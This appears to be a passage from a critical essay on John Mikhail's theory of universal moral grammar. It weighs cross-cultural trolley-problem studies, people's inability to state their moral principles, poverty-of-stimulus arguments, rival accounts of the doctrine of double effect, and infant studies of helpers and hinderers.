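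The levels varied widely between countries. Awad and colleagues found that people were less willing to endorse a sacrifice in societies where it is hard to replace friends and groups. Their explanation is that refusing to sacrifice someone marks a person as a trustworthy companion, which matters more when companions are hard to replace. Mikhail could treat the shared order as a sign of a shared moral grammar and attribute the differences in level to culture. But his model predicts verdicts, and people who rank acts in the same order can still reach very different verdicts about them. Endorsement averaged 51% in the footbridge case, compared with 10% for Ian in the book, which shows how much the level can change with the sample and the question.

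Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, compared 327 Russians with 332 people from English-speaking Western countries. Each person rated thirty dilemmas on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory. Both groups judged harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, although Western men were more willing than Russian men to sacrifice one person for five. The paper also reviews work with rural Maya, who drew the same distinction between means and side effects but, unlike Western participants, judged harmful acts no more harshly than harmful omissions. In several other small-scale societies, people differed considerably in how much weight they gave to an agent's intentions. This variation is a problem for a universal moral grammar that relies so heavily on intention.

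The effect of physical force seems at least as widespread as the effect of using someone as a means. In *Situational Factors Shape Moral Judgements in the Trolley Dilemma*, Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's experiments in 45 countries. Personal force, meaning that the agent pushes the victim with their own muscles, affected judgments in all three of the cultural regions they compared, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. Greene had also found that force matters more when the agent harms the victim as a means. Bago and colleagues confirmed this in Western countries, but the evidence elsewhere was inconclusive.

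### Can people state their principles?

The book's other major claim is that people cannot state the principles behind their moral judgments. Psychologists had already found cases in which people were sure of a verdict but could not give a reason for it. In Jonathan Haidt's experiments, which Cushman and Greene (2011) describe, people condemned incest between siblings because the siblings would regret it, but still condemned it when told that the siblings enjoyed it. Eventually they said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. Cushman and Greene caution that people's justifications are sometimes more considered than these early experiments suggest.

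Hauser and colleagues looked for the same thing in trolley problems. They asked 597 people to explain, with no time limit, why they had allowed Denise to turn the train but had not allowed Frank to push the man. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories, so "Frank has to push someone" would pass. They set aside 267 explanations that were blank or added something to the story. Of the remaining 330, 70% were insufficient. Some people wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others cited the number of lives saved in Denise's case and the wrongness of killing in Frank's, without saying why the two cases called for different reasons. People who had read some moral philosophy did better, but only 41% of them gave a sufficient explanation.

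The test was generous, which makes the failure rate more striking. Its weak point is that the researchers set aside a group of people, including some who said that a man's body cannot stop a train. That is a good reason for condemning Frank, and it may be their real one. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people add such assumptions because they cannot otherwise account for their verdicts, but the data don't show whether the assumption or the verdict came first. About 39% of all 597 people gave an explanation that the researchers judged insufficient, so it would be wrong to say that most people tried to explain themselves and failed.

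People can state some moral principles more easily than others. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser tested three principles by asking people to justify their different verdicts on closely matched stories. About four-fifths could explain why they judged a harmful act more harshly than a harmful omission, and about three-fifths could explain why they judged harm by physical contact more harshly than harm without it. Only about a third could explain why they judged harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect. This supports Mikhail on the principle he cares about most. But "largely unconscious" is too sweeping a description of moral principles in general, since people can readily state at least one that affects their judgments.

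### What does a missing explanation prove?

Someone who can't explain a moral judgment isn't necessarily following an unconscious principle, just as a cyclist who can't say how he stays upright isn't necessarily solving equations of motion unconsciously. A person who condemns Frank and cannot say why may be applying double effect without knowing it. But he may also be applying some other rule, feeling horror at the thought of pushing a man to his death, or noticing that the case resembles a murder. Evidence for a particular unconscious rule has to come from his verdicts, which must follow the rule in cases where the other explanations predict different verdicts.

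That is why Hauser and colleagues rely so heavily on Ned and Oscar. Both men throw a switch, so an aversion to pushing cannot explain why anyone would judge them differently. Few people judged them differently in a single session, so an average of twenty weeks later the researchers wrote to people who had judged only one of the stories and asked about the other. Of the 207 who replied, 33% allowed Oscar's act and condemned Ned's. After the researchers discarded unclear explanations for this difference, 23 remained, of which 20 were insufficient.

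The way they chose these people weakens the result. They wrote only to those who had already condemned Ned or allowed Oscar, the answers that fit double effect. This excluded anyone who would have allowed Ned's act and condemned Oscar's. Opinion on Ned is almost evenly divided, and some people will answer such a question differently after five months for no particular reason. Without knowing how many would have switched in the opposite direction, we can't tell how many of the 33% were following a principle and how many had merely wavered and so had no principle, conscious or unconscious, to state.

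People are also unaware of influences on their moral judgments that nobody would call principles. Sackris and Dale (2024) argue that features of the situation and of the person judging affect moral verdicts in ways that show how little insight we have into our own judgments. For example, people who have just read the footbridge story tend to judge the switch case differently from people who read the switch case first. Mikhail would call this a performance error and exclude it from the moral grammar, which is reasonable. But people are no more aware of the effect of reading order than of double effect, so the fact that an influence is unconscious is no reason to assign it to competence.

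## Are the rules specific to morality, and are they innate?

When people cannot say what influenced a moral judgment, the influence might come from a mental system that deals only with morality, or from how they think about causes and intentions in general. The core of either could be inborn or learned in childhood. Universal moral grammar requires both a separate moral system and an inborn core, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other.

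Whether an ability is specialised is a separate question from whether it is innate. Reading is a specialised skill that nobody has at birth. The ability to see one event as the cause of another may be inborn, but people apply it to billiard balls as well as to murders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes experiments by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby in which people looked for violations of rules. They made fewer mistakes with a minimum drinking age than with an abstract rule linking numbers and colours. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that moral judgment evolved as a specialised capacity, which would give it an innate core. But the experiments show only that people reason better about drinking ages, which could be because most adults have had years of practice with such rules.

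### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Chomsky argued that children are born expecting rules of grammar that depend on the structure of a sentence. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child who had heard only short questions might guess that the rule is to move the first "is", and would then say "Is the man who tall is happy?" Chomsky's reason for thinking the expectation is innate was that children don't make this mistake, although they hear very few sentences that would correct it.

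The moral version runs as follows:

1. Children come to draw complex moral distinctions.
2. The examples, instruction and correction they receive fit many simpler rules equally well.
3. Children nonetheless arrive at much the same distinctions.
4. Something inborn must therefore guide them.

This differs from the poverty of the perceptual stimulus, in which a trolley story leaves out facts that an adult needs for a single judgment. Here, the child's experience over a whole childhood lacks the information needed to learn the rule.

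Mikhail gave some evidence for the first step in a 2007 article, *Universal Moral Grammar*. Children of three and four use an agent's intention to distinguish two acts with the same result. They also distinguish moral wrongs such as theft from breaches of convention such as wearing pyjamas to school. But the book does not assess the argument in detail. Phelan reports that Mikhail postpones it partly because he considers the question of what moral knowledge consists of logically prior to how people acquire it. Phelan doubts this, because linguists could appreciate Chomsky's argument before they had a good account of what speakers know, and because studies of children might help to show what adults know.

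Phelan is right that the two inquiries can proceed together. But the argument for innateness depends on how well we can describe what children learn, since we have to specify a rule before we can show that experience is too poor to teach it. If the rule is double effect, the third step is also doubtful, because adults are almost evenly divided about the Ned case.

### Could a child be born with the concept of battery?

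Demont sees a problem for Mikhail whether children are born with the concept of battery or learn it. The claim that they are born with it is unfalsifiable, he argues, because if a study found that young children lacked the concept, a defender could say that the study had not set aside enough distractions. If children learn the concept, he argues, Mikhail must give up his internalism, the view that states inside the person explain moral intuitions, because people would have to learn the definition from something like court cases.

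The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks. English speakers learn the word "dog" from other people, but their knowledge of it is still in their heads, where a Chomskyan can study it. Similarly, if people learned the concept of battery, that would count against innateness but not against internalism.

The charge of unfalsifiability is harder to answer when the supposedly inborn concept includes "hypothetical consent". Mikhail's later work on harmful battery suggests a way to divide the concept. He hypothesises that humans may share the prima facie case (the act, the intention and the harmful contact) with some other animals, while the defences may be uniquely human. He offers this as a way to investigate Charles Darwin's conjecture that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed far enough.

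On this view, a baby might start with a reaction to one creature deliberately hurting another, without needing to understand consent, and learn the exceptions later. This could be tested. For example, if young children or chimpanzees objected equally to deliberate and accidental blows, that would count against the claim that they have the element of intention.

Mikhail barely discusses research on animals, though, so the proposal is only a hypothesis about them. An animal that attacks someone who deliberately hurt it may only be recognising a threat, without judging that anyone has done wrong. To show that it has a building block of morality, researchers would need some sign that it objects to harmful contact between others when it has nothing to fear itself.

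### Causes and intentions without morality

People may distinguish means from side effects in general and carry the distinction over into morality. *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations* (Cushman and Young, 2011) contrasts two models. In the "basic" model, which Cushman and Young associate with Mikhail, a moral mechanism directly applies a rule about means and side effects. In the "derived" model, people first use ordinary thinking to judge how far the agent caused and intended the result, then apply a simple moral rule, such as one against intentionally causing harm.

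People's moral verdicts on trolley problems affect their answers to questions about causes and intentions, so just asking them those questions is no use. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, people held a driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Cushman and Young therefore wrote stories with the same structure as trolley problems but almost nothing at stake.

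Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes one set of harmful and harmless scenarios. A pilot can reach five drowning people only by accelerating so fast that his passenger falls off the boat and drowns. In one harmful version, the fall is a side effect of the speed. In the other, the passenger's weight is slowing the boat, so the pilot needs him to fall. The harmless versions replace the drowning people with seals that the pilot wants to photograph, and the passenger with seaweed.

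Of forty people recruited at Harvard, half read the moral stories and half read the harmless ones. They rated on seven-point scales how much the agent caused the outcome, how much he intended it, and whether his act was forbidden. The table gives the results for the harmless stories, where people rated all the acts as about equally permissible.

| Comparison | Extra causation seen in the first | Extra intention seen in the first |
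|---|---|---|
| Action and omission | 1.99 points | 0.69 points |
| Means and side effect | No reliable difference | 1.15 points |
| Contact and no contact | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

So people judge the seaweed's fall to be more intended when it helped a pilot reach the seals. They distinguish means from side effects even when there is no wrong to judge, which is good evidence that the distinction is not specific to morality. The sample was small, but intention ratings differed in the same direction in all six pairs of stories that compared a means with a side effect.

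A second experiment, with 500 people online, tested whether the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect influences moral judgment through intention. In one story, a burglar fleeing a policeman knocks a barrel towards a bystander, either to make the policeman stop and help or to make him dive aside. Cushman and Young also wrote versions in which the attempt failed and versions in which the harm was accidental. People judged harm as a means more wrong than harm as a side effect both when the attempt succeeded (5.75 against 5.44 out of 7) and when it failed (5.34 against 4.67). The difference disappeared when the harm was accidental.

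That result fits both the derived model and Mikhail's. His rule against battery requires intention, so it doesn't prohibit accidents. The experiment shows that intention matters, which both sides accept, but it doesn't show what kind of rule makes it matter.

A third experiment compared acts with omissions, a distinction that matters to Mikhail because battery requires an act. People's ratings of the two differed by 1.34 points when they judged how much punishment the agent deserved and by 0.97 when they judged how wrong his behavior was. Cushman and Young had predicted the larger difference for punishment because causation affects judgments of punishment more than judgments of wrongness. They caution that people may also have been following the law, which punishes harmful acts more often than harmful omissions.

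Mikhail's model and the derived model differ less than their labels suggest, because both have moral and nonmoral parts. Mikhail's conversion rules identify causes and intentions before any deontic rule applies, and as Cushman points out, the rules for inferring an agent's goals and knowledge are not specific to morality. The derived model also needs at least one moral rule, against intentional harm. The models differ over what the moral part contains. Mikhail's includes a principle that makes an intended battery impermissible however much good it does. The derived model needs only a simple rule that takes into account how intentional the harm seems. Because harm can seem more or less intentional, this model can easily explain why harming someone as a means usually seems only slightly worse than harming them as a side effect.

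The derived model does not explain why people judged harm by contact more harshly than harm without it in the moral stories. In the harmless stories, contact made no difference to how people judged causes or intentions, so something other than those judgments must make pushing a man off a bridge seem so much worse.

### Predicting verdicts from the structure of an act

Emmanuel Chemla, Paul Egré and Philippe Schlenker also connected moral judgments to ordinary causal thinking in *Predicting moral judgments from causal judgments*. They developed Mikhail's idea that causal analysis is central to moral judgment and that linguistic tests can measure it. According to *Symposium on "Elements of Moral Cognition" in Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*, Mikhail discussed how moral and causal judgments are related in his reply to his commentators.

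Predicting verdicts this way would not refute Mikhail, because his model already makes a verdict depend on who caused what. It also would not show that people judge causation before they judge the act morally. Alicke's cocaine case suggests that people may see an agent as more of a cause because they have already condemned him.

Sydney Levine, Alan Leslie and Mikhail tested the structural descriptions more directly in *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (2018). They drew act trees for two classic dilemmas and used questions about language to find out how people connected the parts of each act. The answers supported the trees, although some were surprising and led to further experiments. This evidence is independent of people's moral verdicts, so it eases the worry that a theorist can draw whatever tree gives the right verdict. It doesn't show that the trees belong to a moral system,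 since people presumably need something like them to understand ordinary actions too, such as why a man is opening a refrigerator.

### Rival explanations of double effect

Cushman's 2014 review describes two proposals that people are responding to other differences between the stories. Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron proposed that people object to harm that an agent causes more directly. Waldmann and Dieterich proposed that people object to acting on the victim instead of on the threat. Both factors affect moral judgments, but neither explains why people judge the two versions of the boat story slightly differently, since the pilot accelerates in both.

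Cushman then asks why intention should matter in the way the derived model says. Someone who wants to hurt people, or who knowingly hurts them, is likely to do it again, so it makes sense to watch for those states of mind. The reason for caring whether the harm was part of the plan is less obvious. Cushman suggests that desire, knowledge and planning usually occur together, so people group them together as "intentional". A planned harm then seems worse because it resembles the typical case.

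Joshua Greene and colleagues looked instead to how people control their own actions. To explain why personal force matters more when the agent harms the victim as a means, they suggest that the brain checks a person's own action plans and raises an alarm at those that involve directly harming someone. A side effect isn't part of the plan, so it raises no alarm. But the account must also explain why people condemn Ian, whose plan is not their own. Cushman answers that they may judge him by imagining themselves doing what he did.

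Cushman develops this with reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. A "model-based" process chooses an act by predicting its results, while a "model-free" process relies on how similar acts turned out before. Because of the model-free process, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing when it is full and leave the food on the floor.

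Planning a complicated task involves setting smaller goals. If model-free learning attaches a value to those goals, hurting someone will have a very low value because it has turned out badly in the past, and a person will recoil from any plan that includes it. A side effect is not a goal, so only the model-based process will count it. Unlike a moral rule about battery, this explanation predicts that people should also avoid unpleasant means when no one else is involved. In preliminary, unpublished work, Cushman found the same distinction between means and side effects in purely selfish choices, such as whether to smear yourself with animal faeces to keep off a hungry wolf.

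Cushman has two objections to treating double effect as part of the design of a moral faculty. The first is that whether a harm is a means or a side effect shifts people's judgments only slightly, while Mikhail's rule draws a sharp boundary. The second is that it is hard to see why natural selection would favour the rule, since the victim dies either way. The first objection is more serious. Mikhail could answer the second by saying that people who refuse to use others as a means make safer companions, which is close to how Awad and colleagues explained differences between countries. It would be harder to show that this benefit actually shaped the human mind.

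Mikhail has a good reply to the rival view that emotion produces these judgments. Greene's early brain-imaging study used 25 "personal" dilemmas, which increased activity in brain areas associated with emotion. Mikhail classified them as a lawyer would and found that 22 describe battery or homicide, two describe rape or sexual battery, and one describes a failure to rescue. Most of the "impersonal" dilemmas concerned things like fraud, theft and environmental policy. So the study compared violent crimes with a mixture of other problems. People might have felt strongly because they had already recognised a serious wrong, and the study cannot show which came first. But a lawyer's ability to classify the stories as battery doesn't show that readers unconsciously did so, and Mikhail needs separate evidence for that.

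### What could a child learn from a few examples?

The poverty argument assumes that a child's experience doesn't provide enough evidence to identify the right rule. Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that it provides more evidence than it seems to, because a sensible learner also notices which examples never come up.

Suppose a child's parents scold her for hitting her brother, breaking his toys and pulling his hair, but never for failing to stop another child from doing so. These scoldings fit both a narrow rule against causing harm and a broad rule against causing harm or letting it happen. Say the narrow rule forbids ten kinds of behaviour, and the broad rule forbids those ten and thirty more. If the broad rule were in force and scoldings came at random, each would have a one in four chance of falling within the narrow ten, and all three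 would do so one time in 64. Under the narrow rule, all three would certainly fall within the ten. The three scoldings therefore favour the narrow rule by 64 to one, though the child might have started out thinking the broad rule more plausible.

Nichols and colleagues call this the size principle, and psychologists also use it to explain how children learn words. A child who hears "dalmatian" applied to three spotted dogs soon stops thinking the word means "animal". The same kind of inference weakens the second step of the poverty argument, because the child can reject the broad rule without being told it is wrong.

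To learn either rule, a child must already have ideas of acting, causing and harming, and she must find both rules worth considering. Those ideas might be inborn without being moral. Her parents' scolding must also fit the rule she is to learn. Parents do scold children for side effects, such as breaking a lamp while chasing a ball, so it is unclear whether a child could learn double effect from being scolded.

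But if ordinary thinking about intention already treats a means as more intended than a side effect, a child who learns only "don't hurt people on purpose" will judge the two differently without being taught the distinction or having an innate moral faculty that supplies it. That would remove what had looked like one of the best examples for the poverty argument, a subtle moral principle that people follow but that hardly anyone could have taught them.

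Some accounts go further and explain moral learning entirely through general learning abilities. People learn their way around a town by building a mental map that includes its risks and rewards. Infants may form similar models of the people around them, including who is likely to help or harm whom. On this view, moral learning requires considerable innate ability to learn but no innate moral faculty.

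### What do babies prefer?

Evidence from babies would help show whether moral rules are innate, because babies have had so little time to learn. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that infants of six and ten months, after watching a figure struggle up a hill, preferred a character who pushed it up over one who pushed it down. Of 28 infants, 26 reached for the helper. Mikhail counts this study among eight well-known pieces of work in ethics and psychology that rely on acts of harmful battery. In this case, the battery is the push that sends the climber down the hill.

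Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories across five continents and did not reproduce the result. They tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months and included 567 in the analysis. In the main condition, 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. The preference may be much weaker than the first study suggested, emerge at a later age, or not exist.

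This removes some of the most striking support for an inborn moral sense but doesn't rule one out. Reaching for a toy is a poor measure of moral judgment, and an innate capacity can take years to appear, as puberty does. Even a strong preference for helpers would not have come close to establishing Mikhail's conclusion, because a baby could like helpful characters without having any rule about which acts are forbidden. The abilities of three- and four-year-olds are closer to what his theory describes, but by that age children have heard "no" many times and have had plenty of practice working out other people's intentions.
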